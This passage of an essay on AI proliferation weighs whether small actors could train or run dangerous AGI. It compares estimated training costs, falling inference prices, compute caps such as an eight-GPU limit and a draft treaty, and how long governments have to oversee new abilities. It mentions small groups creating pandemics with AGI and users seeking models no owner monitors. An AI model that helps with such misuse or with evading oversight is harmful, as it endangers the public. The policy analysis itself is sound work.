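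A small actor can still use a model it could never have afforded to train if the developer rents out access over the internet or releases the parameters, or if spies or competitors steal them. The developer keeps some control when it rents out access, but it can't take back parameters it has released.

A lead also matters less where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders little room to improve, so later advances let latecomers catch up. General intelligence probably has no such ceiling at the human level, and a large developer could go well past it. For a particular task, however, the level of performance needed may be fixed.

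In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that small actors matter even if larger AGIs will always be smarter, because the ability to create a pandemic depends on how capable an AGI is in absolute terms, not on whether someone else has a smarter one. He doubts that the owners of the most powerful systems would use them to protect the world from reckless small groups. They might fail to coordinate, attack might be easier than defense, or they might not try. He compares this with the failure to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though many capable people and institutions could have worked on a ban.

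Pilz and colleagues are more hopeful about defense, at least in cybersecurity, where a leading model could find and fix vulnerabilities before weaker models exploit them. But they agree that biology may favor attackers, because even an excellent model might not find a cure for a pathogen that a somewhat weaker model had designed. A 200-fold advantage in computation may therefore provide little protection against biological attacks.

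### Who would have the method first

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that, once the new kind of algorithm is known and developed, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. That number depends on which of the prices above is right. If training takes about 2.5e21 FLOP, as Byrnes guesses, renting the chips would cost less than $5,000, and tens of thousands is a cautious estimate. At $1.2 million, plenty of companies, universities and rich individuals could still pay, but at $120 million far fewer could.

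A small actor that can afford a run may still be unable to carry it out. Meta's engineers dealt with constant interruptions even on a design they knew well. Byrnes's condition that the method is already "developed" therefore matters, because it means others have turned an idea into something a competent team can repeat.

The opposing view is that large companies would find the method first, or adopt it so quickly that it would not matter who found it. Pilz and colleagues support the first claim, noting that these companies can pay for large teams, attract leading researchers and often discover algorithmic advances first.

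Byrnes replies that people run far more experiments on small computers than on giant ones, so a startup or a university group could find an algorithm that learns much faster. It might then try to reach human level on the chips it already had, without first adapting the method to a huge cluster or convincing investors. If the remaining work took only a few person-years, larger companies might not notice in time.

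In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image classifier that started the modern deep learning boom, on two gaming graphics cards. A small group had made the discovery, but its advantage was brief, because the researchers published their results and within months sold their company to Google, which was richer.

Publishing the method would probably favor the large developers again. At $1.2 million per upbringing, Anthropic's computing budget would pay for about 90 a day, so a company of that size could begin testing a published method almost immediately. A small actor would be more likely to stay ahead if it kept the method secret and if the algorithm ran badly on large clusters, but secrecy would also keep the number of capable actors close to one. A small group leading is therefore a different outcome from tens of thousands of actors having the method,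 although one could follow the other. If tens of thousands of actors had it, large companies would almost certainly have it too.

### Falling prices

A small actor could also wait for AI to get cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes Epoch AI's study of the lowest price at which any model reached a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents per question to score 75 percent on a graduate-level science exam. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold reduction.

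The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors arrive. Part of the early drop would then come from shrinking profit margins.

Other estimates differ, partly because they use different tests and methods.

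| Source | Yearly fall in the price of a given performance |
|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, all five tests | 13-fold |
| Roodman and Bye, games | 7- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye, mathematics | 16- to 19-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold |
| *How persistent is the inference cost burden* | 5- to 10-fold |

*The Price of Progress* (2025) also cites earlier results, with price declines ranging from 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it. At the fastest rate in the article's range, the price would drop to $5,000 after a year and $500 after two. The decline may slow, according to the same article, because a model can probably shrink only so far before it loses the ability.

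These figures are all for running an already-trained model. They don't show that training gets 13 times cheaper each year, and they don't apply to the price of an upbringing, which already assumes the best algorithm we know to be possible. Only cheaper chips can reduce that price. Pilz and colleagues report that the computation a dollar buys on GPUs has doubled about every two years. At that pace, the $120 million upbringing in the table would come within a small actor's budget in about seven years. That forecast is uncertain, since the rent for an H100 rose during much of 2026.

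The cost of training with known methods falls faster, because the algorithms improve as well. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that models become about three times cheaper to develop each year. Renting the GPU time needed to train Llama 3.1 405B would cost $85 million at October 2026 prices. Two years of that trend would reduce the cost of a model of similar quality to about $9 million, which a small actor could just afford. The companies that were at the frontier in 2024 can benefit from the same trend, and they have since built better models.

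Running somebody else's model at home involves a much shorter wait. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures, including academic exams and users' preferences. The lag may be longer for agent work, because a small model that does well on exams may not manage long projects equally well.

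Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because the performance effect also makes frontier models cheaper to run at any given level of performance. A paying customer may well prefer the newer model, but someone who wants a model with no owner monitoring its use will accept one that is a year old.

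### Caps on computing power

If better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a dangerous system, a fixed legal limit on training becomes weaker every year. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky therefore called for a ceiling on the computation anyone may use to train an AI, to be lowered as algorithms improve. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares suggested that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring.

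Eight H100s at 4e14 FLOP/s each could do an upbringing's computation in the following times:

| Computation needed | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess, 2.5e21 FLOP | 9 days |
| Upbringing at F = 1e13 | 23 days |
| Upbringing at F = 1e15 | 6 years |
| Upbringing at F = 1e17 | 620 years |

A limit of eight GPUs would be a serious obstacle if F is 1e15, but hardly any obstacle if Byrnes is right. The limit would hinder the search more than the final run, because a group that needs thousands of experiments would have to run them all on the same few chips.

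The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both men work, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP. A single upbringing at an F of 1e15 would be legal under that limit. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient, but such research is much harder to police than a data center.

Byrnes thinks the relevant research consists largely of people trying out small models and publishing their results and code. He considers government regulation of this work so unlikely that he calls discussing it a waste of time. He also worries that campaigns against large language models help the researchers who concern him most, because those researchers can say they dislike language models too and present their alternatives as easier to control.

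Existing hardware limits what a cap could do. Byrnes thinks it's too late to discover AGI algorithms before the world has enough chips for anyone to run them right away, which some people argue would be safer. People had bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s by January 2023, mostly for gaming, and he believes one of them is probably enough. Production has grown enormously since then. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped AI chips for Google with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. A small actor's 1,000 GPUs would be a two-thousandth of that quarter's shipments.

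Pilz and colleagues expect oversight of the largest developers to catch the most severe dangers first, "at least for a time", because those companies will usually be the first to train a model with a new dangerous ability. Governments could use the interval before the ability spreads to test models, share warnings and build defenses. The faster training gets cheaper, the shorter that interval will be. If the cost fell threefold each year, an ability that first appeared in a $1 billion training run would come within reach of a $10 million budget after about four years. A sudden thousandfold improvement in algorithms could remove the interval.
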